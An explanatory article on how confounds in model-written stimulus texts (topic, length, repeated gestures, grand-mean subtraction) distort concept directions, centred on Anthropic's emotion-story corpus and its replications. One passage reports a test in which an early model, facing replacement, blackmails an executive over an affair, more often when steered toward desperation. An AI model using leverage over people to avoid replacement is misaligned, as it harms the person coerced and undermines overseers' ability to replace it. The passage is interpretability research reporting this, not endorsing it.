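# Stimulus set confounds when extracting concept directions from synthetic text

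## How a concept direction is computed and how a confound enters it

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, often use concept directions. A concept direction is a vector in a language model's internal space that researchers take to stand for a concept such as fear, honesty or formality. To find one, they gather texts that show the concept and texts that lack it, run the model on both groups, and take the difference between the two groups' average internal states. Together, the texts are called the stimulus set, a term from psychology. Another language model now often writes them.

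A confound is any property of the texts, other than the concept, that differs between the groups. If most of the fear texts take place in forests at night and most of the comparison texts in kitchens, the subtraction can't separate fear from the forest setting, so the resulting direction contains both.

### From texts to a vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it. The value of the vector at one token after one layer is called an activation. An activation has from about a thousand to several thousand numbers, depending on the model.

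A text of 200 tokens yields 200 activations at each layer, but the subtraction needs one vector per text. Some researchers take the activation at the last token. Others pool the activations, usually by averaging over all tokens or over those after some starting point. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared vectors from whole responses with vectors from only the first, middle or last five tokens. The vectors from the short windows steered the model much less, and in Llama 3.1 some of them steered it in the wrong direction.

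Pooling over many tokens preserves features that persist across them and blurs short-lived ones. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a running average over the words of a story blurred the points where ambition entered and left, because most of the averaged words had nothing to do with ambition. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) traces long-range correlations in activations to slow features that govern long stretches of text. Removing those features reduced the correlations, while removing a short-lived one did not. Topic is plausibly a slow feature. If so, pooling is as well suited to capturing a story's subject as its mood.

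Once each text has one vector, the standard method is the difference of means, which subtracts the average vector of the comparison texts from the average vector of the target texts. A stimulus set that covers dozens of concepts often has no natural comparison group. In that case, researchers average all the class means into a grand mean and subtract it from each class mean, as Anthropic did with its stories about 171 emotions. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a similar method, subtracting the mean of the whole dataset, as a common heuristic when there are no matched comparison texts.

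The resulting vector can be used as a probe by taking its dot product with a new activation, which gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. It can also be used to steer the model, since adding it to the residual stream during generation pushes the output toward the concept and subtracting it pushes the output away. In a demonstration from EasySteer, a steering toolkit by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), a model steered with a sentiment vector was asked to comfort Alice, whose dog had died. It replied that losing a pet is "a very special and joyful occasion".

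Researchers often use one vector for both probing and steering. For instance, *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used the weights of probes that tell pairs of emotions apart as steering vectors. But Sadeghi and Becker found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) that the two tasks do not have the same best direction. They built a continuous family of directions between a statistically tuned probe and the plain difference of means, and tested it on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was either the best direction for probing or one closer to the difference of means.

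Many concept directions represent emotions, which psychologists place on two main axes. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Terror and elation are both high in arousal, while boredom and contentment are both low. A set of fear texts can therefore differ from its comparison texts in arousal alone, and much of the "fear" direction then represents arousal.

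In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which takes the difference between the activations of a single pair of contrasting prompts. The same year, Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, which takes the main axis of many such differences. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues averaged the differences over many pairs, which gives the difference of means, and called the method contrastive activation addition.

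Writing texts by hand became impractical once the method needed dozens of texts per concept and researchers wanted hundreds of concepts. A language model can write a text about any named concept, and the prompt supplies the label. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering and concept detection, reports a cost of less than $0.00006 per example. It uses 72 positive texts per concept and 500 concepts per task, so at that price the positive texts for a whole task cost about two dollars.

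### What the subtraction keeps

Suppose that a text's activation is the sum of a baseline that all texts share, a concept part *c* if the text shows the concept, a topic part *t* if the text is on a certain topic, and noise that differs from text to text. This is a simplification, but it has some support. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split activations into a global mean, a part for the token's position, a part for the surrounding text, and a remainder. They found that the parts for the surrounding text cluster by topic and are nearly orthogonal to the parts for position. The support comes from this structure rather than from the split itself, since any table of vectors can be split that way.

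Let *p*₁ be the share of target texts that are on the topic, and *p*₀ the share of comparison texts. The target texts average to baseline + *c* + *p*₁*t*, and the comparison texts average to baseline + *p*₀*t*. The baseline cancels in the subtraction:

direction = *c* + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*t* + leftover noise

The direction is the sum of two terms: the concept part, and the topic part multiplied by the topic's imbalance between the two groups. Each additional nuisance property adds its own part, multiplied by its own imbalance. For a property that comes in degrees, such as arousal, the imbalance is the difference between the two groups' average levels of that property.

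Suppose the concept and topic effects are orthogonal, with sizes 1 and 2, and that 90% of the target texts are on the topic, compared with 20% of the comparison texts. The topic then contributes (0.9 − 0.2) × 2 = 1.4, and the computed direction is (1, 1.4). Its cosine with the true concept is 1/√2.96, or 0.58, and its cosine with the topic is 0.81. If the concept is fear and the topic is forests, the vector labeled "fear" aligns more closely with forests than with fear.

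Scaled to length 1 and used as a probe, this vector gives a score of 1.63 to a text on the topic without the concept, but only 0.58 to a text with the concept and without the topic. A fear probe with this confound would score a calm description of a forest nearly three times as high as a description of real fear in a kitchen.

In the formula, a topic's contribution depends on the difference in its frequency between the two groups, not on how common it is overall. If 90% of the texts in each group were set in forests, the topic would cancel completely, however large its effect on the activations. Varying the topics does not remove the confound if the mix of topics differs between the groups.

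More texts do not help. Noise differs from text to text and averages away, while the imbalance belongs to the way someone built the set and is the same in every batch. Take the same example in a space of 1,000 dimensions, with noise of variance 0.5 in each, and *n* texts per group. The leftover noise in the direction then has an expected squared length of 1000/*n*. The approximate cosine between the extracted direction and the true concept is:

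| Texts per group | Topic balanced | Topic at 90% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | 0.995 | 0.58 |

At 100 texts the two designs look about equally bad, and a researcher might reasonably conclude that the set is too small. At 10,000 the balanced design gives a direction close to the concept's, while the unbalanced design is close to its ceiling of 0.58. Adding texts reduces noise but doesn't remove the bias in the unbalanced design.

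An imbalance in the stimulus set also makes two common checks misleading. If a researcher splits a large unbalanced set in half and extracts a direction from each half, the two directions will agree almost perfectly, since both halves have the same imbalance. Accuracy on held-out texts from the same generator will be very high for the same reason.

The same arithmetic applies to grand-mean subtraction. It removes whatever all the classes share, such as the habits of a single story writer, and keeps whatever one class has more of than the average class. Suppose there are ten emotions, one with 90% of its texts on the topic and the other nine with 20% each. The average share is 27%, so the imbalance for the first emotion is 0.63 and the topic contributes 1.26. The concept part also shrinks, from 1 to 0.9, because the class makes up a tenth of the grand mean, so the ratio of topic to concept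 is still 1.4.

AXBENCH shows how easily such imbalances arise in ordinary practice. For each concept, a model first picks a genre (text, code or mathematics), and the positive examples answer instructions from that genre. The negative examples answer instructions from all genres, 70% text and 15% each of code and mathematics. For a programming concept, all of the positives but only 15% of the negatives answer code instructions, an imbalance of 0.85. GPT-4o mini also wrote all of the positives, while the model under study wrote the negatives, an imbalance of 1, the largest possible. How much these imbalances affect the vectors depends on how strongly genre and writer affect the activations, which can't be determined from the design. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, warn that a simple difference of means can absorb topic,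 writing style and length, and they deliberately introduced a topic imbalance to measure the damage.

A tuned probe does somewhat better, and the method of Sadeghi and Becker helps explain why. The probe end of their family of directions divides out the variation within each group, so an axis along which texts of the same group already differ a lot gets less weight. In the worked example, topic varies within both groups, which raises the variance along the topic axis from 0.5 to 1.0, while the variance along the concept axis is 0.5. The adjusted direction is (2, 1.4), and its cosine with the concept rises from 0.58 to 0.82. But the correction needs texts that break the pattern. If every target text is on the topic and no comparison text is, topic does not vary within either group, so the adjustment changes nothing and the cosine stays at 0.45. The adjusted direction is also not an obvious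 choice for steering, which worked better in Sadeghi and Becker's tests with directions closer to the raw difference of means.

### Length

Length is an awkward confound because texts that are alike in topic, style and emotion can still differ in length. Suppose that activations drift by a small fixed vector *b* with every token, whatever the text is about, and that a researcher averages the activations from token 50 to the end. The average token position is 100 in a 150-token text and 150 in a 250-token text, so the averaged vectors differ by 50*b* even if the texts don't differ in concept.

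In general, the gap is half the difference in length times *b*. Starting the pool later does not shrink the gap, because it shifts both averages by the same amount. Reading only the last token doubles it, to 100*b*. If *b* is a fiftieth of the size of the concept effect, it is too small to notice between neighboring tokens, but 50*b* is as large as the concept effect. If *b* is also at right angles to the concept, the cosine between the computed direction and the concept falls to 0.71.

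Song and Zhong found that the position part drifts along a smooth curve in a few dimensions, often a spiral, so *b* is best read as the slope over the range of positions in question. Few measurements of that slope have been published for pooled concept directions in chat models, and most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect.

Two papers bear on whether activations carry absolute position at all. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which by design represents only the distances between tokens. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, nevertheless found absolute position in the attention patterns of such models. They traced it to the causal mask, the rule that a token can draw only on earlier tokens, and to the residual stream, through which the first token's state influences later tokens. *Give it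 Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) reports that probes on a rotary encoder recovered little of a token's position, with an R² between 0.06 and 0.32 depending on the layer. The results are probably compatible, because an encoder lets every token draw on every other and so has no causal mask to introduce position information. Chat models do have a causal mask, so the drift deserves more suspicion in them.

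Activations also change along a text in ways that a constant *b* misses. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that activations occupy steadily more dimensions at later positions, a change in spread that need not move the average. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked activations along a persona direction over long conversations. The average for each turn often drifted in conversations about philosophy or therapy but stayed mostly stable in those about code. If drift depends on topic, differences in length and topic can amplify each other's effects.

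Models represent length itself, too. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens of a response remained. On grade-school math problems with Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was off by about 37 tokens on average, against 70 for the best constant guess. Adding the probe's direction to the residual stream made responses longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. If an emotion direction picked up some of this length signal, steering with it would change the output's length as well as its emotion, and a reader could easily mistake the change in length for an effect of the emotion.

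The closest thing to a direct test of pooling comes from text encoders, smaller models that turn a document into a single vector. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and measured how similar the resulting vectors were to one another. In DeBERTa, whose token vectors they averaged, the mean cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. It rose from 0.452 to 0.612 in a second encoder and barely changed in a third. Longer comments were closer to the average vector. Subtracting that average, the counterpart of removing a grand mean, did not eliminate the effect of length in DeBERTa, where similarity was then high for very short and very long comments and close to zero at forty words.

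They also ran a placebo test, replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length. The placebo reproduced 81% of a difference between political camps that Liu had earlier reported as a real change in discourse. Chat models may behave differently, and similarity between texts is not the same quantity as a concept direction. But they found that pooled vectors move with text length, and the same effect would tilt a concept direction.

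In probing datasets, text length often predicts the label. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, looked for a direction that separates reasoning from factual recall, starting with competition math problems and trivia questions. Token count alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.994 (the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance). Strict pairing by length left only 20 texts. Nabi then drew on four datasets and matched the groups in bins of ten tokens, which kept 400 texts and lowered the AUC for length to 0.66. A classifier using only word frequencies still reached 0.99 on the matched set, so the extracted direction's perfect score is weak evidence that it represents reasoning.

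Much smaller length gaps can also introduce a confound. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction between prompts that described research methods soundly and prompts that misapplied jargon. The jargon prompts were shorter by 5 tokens in the venture capital scenario, 26 in marketing and 41 in public health, out of roughly 400. Length alone separated the groups with AUCs of 0.49, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. When they removed the length direction from the activations, the probe's average AUC on a new domain fell from 0.92 to 0.79, about a third of its margin over chance. Some of that loss may be real signal, because removing the length direction also removes any part of the concept aligned with it.

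A confound in the texts does not always carry over to the readout. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examined a score read from a model's attention heads and meant to track unfair responses. In its data, length and the fairness label were almost interchangeable, and pooled over all conditions the score correlated with length at −0.76. The researchers predicted that length would drive the score, but within a single condition length explained only 1% of the variance, while the score's correlation with the label was 0.69. The pooled correlation came from differences between the conditions, which varied about 38-fold in average length and also used different prompts.

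One simple fix is to pool every text over the same window, say tokens 50 to 150, so that drift with position cancels. But this doesn't cancel a representation of how much text remains. Within that window, a text of 150 tokens has 50 still to come on average and a text of 250 tokens has 150, which is twice the gap that pooling to the end would give. Merzouk and colleagues measured this signal only in text that the model had generated itself, so its size in stories from another source is unknown. The window also compares the end of a short story with the middle of a long one, and fear may well peak in different places. Matching the lengths when the texts are written avoids both problems. For synthetic text, this mostly means generating more texts than the set needs and discarding the rest. Nabi didn't have that option, because the texts had to be paired from existing datasets, and kept only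 20 of them.

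## Anthropic's 171-emotion story corpus

Much of the recent work on emotion directions starts from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), which Anthropic published in April. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, write 205,200 short stories, then used the stories to extract directions for 171 emotions in the same model.

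Steering with the directions changed the model's behavior. In one test, the model handles a company's email and learns that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction at 5% of the typical size of an activation raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero.

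The meaning of that result depends on what else the direction contains. If the desperate stories also included many deadlines, some of the effect could come from urgency. Arousal alone probably doesn't explain the effect, since subtracting the direction for "nervous", another high-arousal emotion, also raised the blackmail rate.

### Topics, events and the word ban

The list of 171 emotion words runs from "afraid" to "worthless" and has many near-synonyms, such as "angry", "mad", "irate" and "furious". The researchers also listed 100 topics, mostly small upheavals in family life, friendship and work, such as a neighbor wanting to install a fence, a student not getting a scholarship, or two siblings inheriting a house. Claude wrote 12 stories of about a paragraph each for every pair of topic and emotion, or 1,200 stories per emotion.

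Crossing topics with emotions removes the assigned topic as a confound. Each topic supplies exactly 1% of the stories for every emotion, so its imbalance is zero and its term drops out of the subtraction. But this balances only the premise the writer received, not the events the writer invented.

The paper's appendix contains 60 sample stories, five for each of 12 emotions. Three share the topic of someone finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. In the desperate version, the man's rent check has bounced, his phone no longer works, and he is pawning his headphones when he sees the ring. In the guilty version, he pawned the ring himself during a bachelor party in Las Vegas and lied to his fiancée. In the happy version, he has been whistling all morning and walks back the long way to enjoy the sunshine. The subtraction removes the ring and the shop because all three stories include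 them, but it leaves the debt, the lie and the sunshine, which each appear in only one.

Some of this is unavoidable because the topics are mild, and a writer who has to put a desperate character in a pawn shop must invent a reason for the desperation. That reason helps the reader recognize the emotion, so it isn't a confound the way a forest is, but it becomes one if the writer keeps using the same few reasons. "Bankrupt" was among the five words whose probability the "desperate" direction increased most. That may reflect what desperation means or how often Claude's desperate characters run out of money.

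Crossing emotions with topics also forces some odd pairings. *emo-qwen*, by the pseudonymous apathyofthestars, is a public remake of the corpus generated with a different model, Qwen3.5-27B. One example in its documentation is a joyful story about learning that a favorite author plagiarized. According to the documentation, an estimated 5–10% of the stories convey their emotion only weakly. Averaging over 1,200 stories reduces the effect of the weak ones, but they still slightly shrink the concept part of the vector, which makes any leftover confound relatively larger.

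The story prompt forbids the emotion word and its direct synonyms. The writer must convey the feeling through behavior, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. Without the ban, the word "afraid" would appear far more often in the afraid stories than in the others, and the resulting direction might represent little more than that word.

None of the 60 samples contains its own emotion word, but some contain synonyms that are also on the list of 171. One calm story gives its character a "relaxed" posture, and one happy story describes a laugh as "surprised and delighted". A search for the target word would miss these synonyms, and so would the check in Hollowell (2026), *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Hollowell had Claude write the corpus again from the same prompt, read 300 of the new stories, and found none that used its own emotion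 word or an obvious variant of it.

Even if no story used a banned word, the stories would still contain the other words that go with each emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that averaged static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context, can also distinguish emotions under such a ban.

### Repeated names and gestures

Claude's stories couldn't name the emotion, so they had to show it, often through the same few gestures. Characters wipe their sweaty hands on their jeans in four of the 60 samples (two for "nervous", one for "desperate" and one for "guilty"). In four of the five "surprised" stories, somebody's mouth opens, and two of those use the phrase "jaw went slack". Names also repeat, with a Marcus in eight stories and a Chen in five.

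The prompt includes an instruction to make the stories diverse and avoid reusing turns of phrase. But this instruction can only help within a single request, since the writer doesn't see the stories it wrote for other topics or emotions.

Repeated details do more harm to the directions when they are concentrated in one emotion's stories. Marcus appears under seven of the 12 emotions, so subtracting the grand mean should remove most of his influence. The open mouths are concentrated in the surprised stories and the damp jeans in the tense ones, so much of their influence remains after the subtraction. Five stories per emotion is a very small sample, and the pattern may be weaker in the full corpus, but Hollowell found something similar by examining directions rather than stories. In the Gemma model he studied, directions for sixteen fear words responded most strongly to many of the same passages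 of natural text, and he compares the group to a single "racing-heart detector".

The prompt also asks for several stories at once, and stories from one reply may resemble each other more than stories from separate replies. Under a standard correction from survey statistics, if texts come in batches of *m* and two texts from the same batch correlate at *ρ*, then *n* texts carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If all 12 stories for a pairing came from one reply, the 1,200 stories for an emotion would be equivalent to 375 independent stories at a correlation of 0.2, and to about 185 at a correlation of 0.5. The directions would then be noisier than the size of the corpus suggests. Features that recur throughout an emotion's stories, such as the slack jaws, are a worse problem because they don't average out at any sample size.

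Claude Sonnet 4.5 both wrote the stories and supplied the activations, so its stereotypes are arguably part of what the researchers wanted to find. Sofroniew and colleagues make this argument about a related set of dialogues, whose biases may reflect the model's own expectations about emotional responses. The argument works if the goal is to learn what Claude associates with surprise, but it works less well when researchers use the direction to detect surprise in text by other writers, or in the model's reasoning about a spreadsheet, which has no characters to show physical reactions.

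### Pooling and the grand mean

To get one vector per story, the researchers averaged the residual stream from the 50th token to the end, because they expected the emotion to be apparent by then. This leaves out the opening, which often only sets the scene, but it doesn't correct for differences in story length. The prompt asks for paragraphs without specifying how long they should be. One calm sample has about 85 words and one desperate sample about 190. If desperate stories are longer on average across the corpus, any change in activations with token position becomes part of the "desperate" direction.

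Anthropic then averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all emotions. This cancels out Claude's general prose style, which all the stories share.

The grand mean, however, is not a neutral reference point. When the researchers sorted the directions into ten clusters, 57% of the emotions fell into "Fear and Overwhelm" (41), "Despair and Shame" (32) or "Hostile Anger" (25). The average story is therefore probably unhappy, and the "calm" direction, which points from that average toward calm, probably includes a good deal of "not distressed". The recipe also does not match the emotions for intensity or arousal.

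### The neutral projection

The researchers noticed that factors unrelated to emotion sometimes affected activation along their emotion directions. To reduce this effect, they used a second set of synthetic texts, made up of conversations between a person and an AI assistant about programming, facts, office work and practical questions. They prompted for conversations with no emotional content and ruled out pleasantries such as "Great question!".

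They ran the conversations through the model and computed the principal components of the activations, which are the perpendicular axes along which the activations vary most. Call these axes *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, each of length 1, and call the variance along them *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The researchers kept the first *k* axes, just enough to account for half of the total variance:

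(*λ*₁ + … + *λ*ₖ) / (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …) ≥ 0.5

From each emotion direction *v* they then removed the part that lies along those axes:

*v*′ = *v* − (*u*₁·*v*)*u*₁ − … − (*uₖ*·*v*)*uₖ*

The 50% refers to the variance of the neutral conversations, not the share of *v* that the projection removes. In Hollowell's version, the projection removed 18% of the variance of the emotion directions.

Suppose a direction has a component of 1 along the true emotion, 0.8 along an axis that separates code from prose, and 0.8 along an axis that tracks how much a text describes a character's body. Its cosine with the emotion is 0.66. The neutral conversations differ a lot in how much code they contain, so the code axis is among the first *k* principal components, and the projection removes it. This raises the cosine to 0.78, which is the most the projection can achieve, because the neutral conversations contain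 no characters with bodies to describe and the body axis therefore stays.

This limit follows from how principal components work. The variance of the neutral texts along any unit vector *f* equals *λ*₁(*u*₁·*f*)² + *λ*₂(*u*₂·*f*)² + …, where *λ*ᵢ is the variance along principal axis *u*ᵢ. None of these terms can be negative, so if the neutral texts don't vary along *f*, every term is zero. Every axis with nonzero variance is then perpendicular to *f*, and removing those axes leaves the emotion direction's component along *f* unchanged.

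Fictional narration is a property of this kind, since assistant conversations about programming and geography don't narrate. The stories being fiction does little harm in itself, because all 171 emotions share that property and subtracting the grand mean removes it. The problem is properties that vary only within fiction, such as how much of a story describes bodies, how much is dialogue between characters, and who narrates. The story prompt asks for a mix of first-person and third-person narration but doesn't fix the shares. In the samples, three of the five stories for each of "angry", "afraid" and "proud" are in the first person, while none are for "desperate" or "loving". With so few stories, this could be chance. But if the full corpus has such differences, subtracting the grand mean won't remove them, and the neutral conversations provide no axis for doing so.

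One remedy is to use neutral stories instead of neutral conversations. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), which applies the recipe to two small open models, uses 40 such stories. Narration can vary across them, but they can define at most 39 axes if each story contributes one vector.

The same mathematics explains why the neutral conversations had to be free of emotion. The projection leaves intact whatever doesn't vary among them. But the conversations drew on the same 100 topics as the stories, including an eviction notice and a dead parent's bucket list, and even a dry exchange about eviction may shift the model's activations toward the unpleasant. If so, valence varies somewhat among the "neutral" texts, and the projection removes a little of it from every emotion direction.

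Sofroniew and colleagues report that the projection smoothed out some token-to-token fluctuation and that their qualitative findings also held without it. This is good evidence that the findings don't depend on the properties that vary most among the conversations. Comparing results with and without the projection can't test for confounds specific to fiction, because both the raw and the projected directions contain them.

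### The checks

The researchers read ten randomly chosen stories for each of thirty emotions and confirmed that the intended emotion was present. These 300 stories were about 0.15% of the corpus. Hollowell repeated the exercise on his own version and passed 298 of 300. Reading stories this way can catch those with the wrong emotion or none, but it doesn't catch confounds, because a story can clearly express desperation even if many of the other desperation stories are also about a bounced check.

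They also found that each direction was most active on the parts of the stories that express the emotion or let a reader infer it. A confound that affects a whole text, such as genre or length, would tend to produce more even activation, so this result counts against confounds of that kind. It doesn't rule out the invented events and stock gestures, which appear in the same parts of the stories as the emotion. The researchers conclude that the directions mainly represent the emotion concepts but are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds".

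Next, Anthropic's researchers measured the directions' activation on a large collection of natural documents, including web text and chatbot conversation logs. The passages with the strongest activation illustrated the corresponding emotions. A direction that mostly captured Claude's storytelling habits would probably have done worse on this test. It is harder to rule out that a direction represents events that accompany an emotion rather than the emotion itself, because people who write about desperation also write about debt.

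The same problem affects a test with 12 short messages that imply an emotion without naming it. The message for "desperate" comes from a user who has been unemployed for 18 months, has no savings and has just received an eviction notice. The "desperate" direction activated on this message, but a direction for money trouble would too.

A test with Tylenol doses controls for much more. The researchers wrote templates in which only a number changes, such as the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol for back pain, and measured activations just before the model's reply. Anthropic's summary article, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that activation of the "afraid" direction rose as the dose became life-threatening, while activation of the "calm" direction fell. Topic, genre, style and length are practically the same in every version, so they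 can't explain the change.

In a related message, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for more. The "terrified" direction barely distinguished the two doses in the model's early layers but separated them clearly in the late ones, so the difference seems to come from what the dose means rather than from the digit. The test can't separate fear from danger, because nobody in the message is afraid and a direction for "somebody is in serious trouble" would behave the same way. It also covers only the few emotions that changing a number can strengthen or weaken.

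The researchers also tested whether the directions carried story content by steering the model with 12 of them while it answered the question "What just happened?" In nearly every case, instead of describing events from the stories, the model replied that it had no context and asked for more. However, the question came at the start of a conversation, where there was little to describe. When they steered the model while it completed the sentence "He feels", it did describe events. Under the "desperate" direction, it wrote that the man had called someone 58 times and was threatening suicide. Those details don't come from any of the sample stories, but they suggest that the direction carries a type of situation along with a feeling.

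### Directions from dialogues

The researchers also had a model write dialogues, instead of stories, between a person and an AI assistant, each assigned a random emotion. They extracted directions for the current speaker's emotion and compared them with the story directions. On the 12 short messages, the two sets agreed fairly well on average (R² of 0.66), but much less for "calm" and "loving". On about 6,300 transcripts of the model's own behavior, the average correlation was 0.65, or about 42% shared variance.

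The comparison shows that much of what the directions measure carries over from narrative to conversation. It can't expose confounds that both sets share, which include the list of topics, the ban on naming the emotion and, very likely, the same habits in inventing details. The researchers also point out that the writing model may follow its instructions better when the two randomly assigned emotions make a plausible pair. Balanced prompts can therefore still produce unbalanced texts, as with the topics of the stories.

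Another experiment with dialogues failed in an instructive way. The researchers wanted a probe for an emotion that a speaker has but doesn't necessarily show. They built dialogues of five kinds, each with a preamble that states how the speaker really feels, and trained a single "mixed" probe to pick the right emotion out of 15. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On held-out dialogues, the probe did far better:

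| What the speaker does | Origin of the speaker's lines | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the emotion | Written to a prompt that names it | 71% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | Written to a prompt that names it | 76% |
| Tells a story with a different emotion | Written to a prompt that names it | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | Written to a prompt that names it | 83% |
| Talks about a neutral subject | Taken from existing dialogues | 39% |

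The researchers then ran the probe on natural documents. The highest-scoring passages had little recognizable emotional content, and the activations were very weak. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned "idiosyncratic patterns in the training data".

The accuracies fit that suspicion. In four of the five conditions, the model wrote the lines with the speaker's real emotion specified, so the emotion could have affected the wording even when the instructions were to hide it. In the fifth, the lines already existed and the model wrote only the preamble, so the emotion could not have affected their wording, and accuracy was about half as high. Alternatively, the model may represent an emotion less strongly when it has no bearing on the conversation. Either way, the probe's 76% accuracy on held-out dialogues from the same model was a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

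The mixed probe's failure also makes the story directions look better, because both came from synthetic text and only the story directions passed the test. But the comparison is incomplete because, as Hollowell notes, the paper reports weak activations on natural documents for the mixed probe and gives no corresponding figures for the story directions.

### Reuse of the recipe

In passages that Hollowell quotes, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that directions from stories "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion" and that they can't be sure they captured only the concepts they intended. Outsiders have the prompts and 60 samples, but they can't easily check how large the problem is because Anthropic released neither the full corpus nor the code. With the full corpus, anyone could count the bounced checks, slack jaws and first-person narrators for each emotion in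 an afternoon.

The prompts were enough for others to adopt the method. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* uses nine stories per emotion from each of two writers, too few to cover the original 100 topics. *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method as an exploratory measure of how simulated witnesses' emotions change over a legal deposition. Even the full-size remake is not fully balanced across topics. Qwen interpreted "aroused" sexually and refused five of the 100 topics, so the "aroused" direction in *emo-qwen* is based on 95 topics, while the other 170 directions are based on all 100.

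## Replications with other story writers and other models

Several researchers have repeated Anthropic's procedure with other language models. Each replication needs a writer model to produce the stories and a reader model to supply the activations, though one model can do both. Replacing only the reader is a weak test for confounds. If Claude's stories about desperation often mention unpaid bills, any capable reader will represent the bills, and its "desperate" direction will include them too. Replacing the writer tests whether the direction depends on details in one model's stories, since another model may include different ones.

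To score their emotion directions, most of these studies compute the principal components of the whole set. They then check whether the emotions' positions on the first component correlate with human ratings of valence, and their positions on the second with ratings of arousal. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found correlations of 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal.

### Two writers and two readers

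*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* crosses writers with readers. Apertus-8B, a Swiss model with public training data, and Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, each wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. Each model then read both sets. The researchers extracted directions at nearly every layer and reported the highest correlation for each combination:

| Writer | Reader | Valence | Arousal |
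|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The paper's layer-by-layer figures differ from these arousal peaks by up to 0.04, which doesn't change the pattern.

Averaged over the two readers, the arousal correlation is 0.43 on Gemma's stories and 0.19 on Apertus's. The stories are the likely source of this difference. Averaged over the two writers, the correlation is 0.31 for both readers, so neither model is simply worse at representing arousal. The models also did no better on their own stories (0.29 on average) than on each other's (0.33). For valence, the correlations for the two writers differed by only 0.04.

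The low correlations for arousal are close to what chance would produce. With about 170 emotions, two unrelated rankings typically have a correlation of around 0.08, positive or negative, and picking the best of 30 or 40 layers raises that figure.

The design can't show which property of the stories matters, because the two sets differ in many ways. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in bodily signs of arousal, but they did not test this. Length may matter, since Apertus's stories average about 215 words and Gemma's about 144. Topic may matter too, because each emotion gets its own small selection of topics. The difference could also be due to chance, since another nine stories per emotion from Apertus might have given a different result. Generating several sets with each writer would show how much chance contributes, and cutting Apertus's stories to the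 length of Gemma's would be an easy way to test the effect of length.

Story length may be a confound. The researchers describe averaging activations over all of a story's tokens, whereas Anthropic started at the 50th. In Apertus, the first component's correlation with valence stayed between 0.0151 and 0.0154 from layer 2 to layer 8 on the model's own stories, and at 0.089 on Gemma's. Something other than valence apparently dominates the first component in these layers. It could be the first token, which in many transformers has a far larger activation than any other. That token has more weight in the average for a short story than for a long one, so the first component may largely sort the emotions by story length.

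A larger crossed comparison comes from Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* They used only six emotions, but had 1,200 stories per emotion from each of three writers and three readers that process both text and images. The share of the variation that falls on the first component depends almost entirely on the writer:

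| Writer | Read by Qwen3-VL | Read by InternVL3.5 | Read by Ministral-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 30.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 38.2% | 37.7% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 40.2% | 40.6% | 41.6% |

The Gemini stories came from an existing public corpus, so a different prompt may explain part of the gap between them and the rest.

Xing and colleagues also extracted directions from four sets of images and compared the distances between the six emotions. These distances had a median rank correlation of 0.95 between two readers given the same material, and 0.66 between two kinds of material given to the same reader, although one set of face photographs accounts for much of the largest disagreement. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.90 for valence and 0.58 for arousal. The arousal figure is weak evidence, because unrelated rankings of six emotions typically correlate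 at about 0.45 or −0.45.

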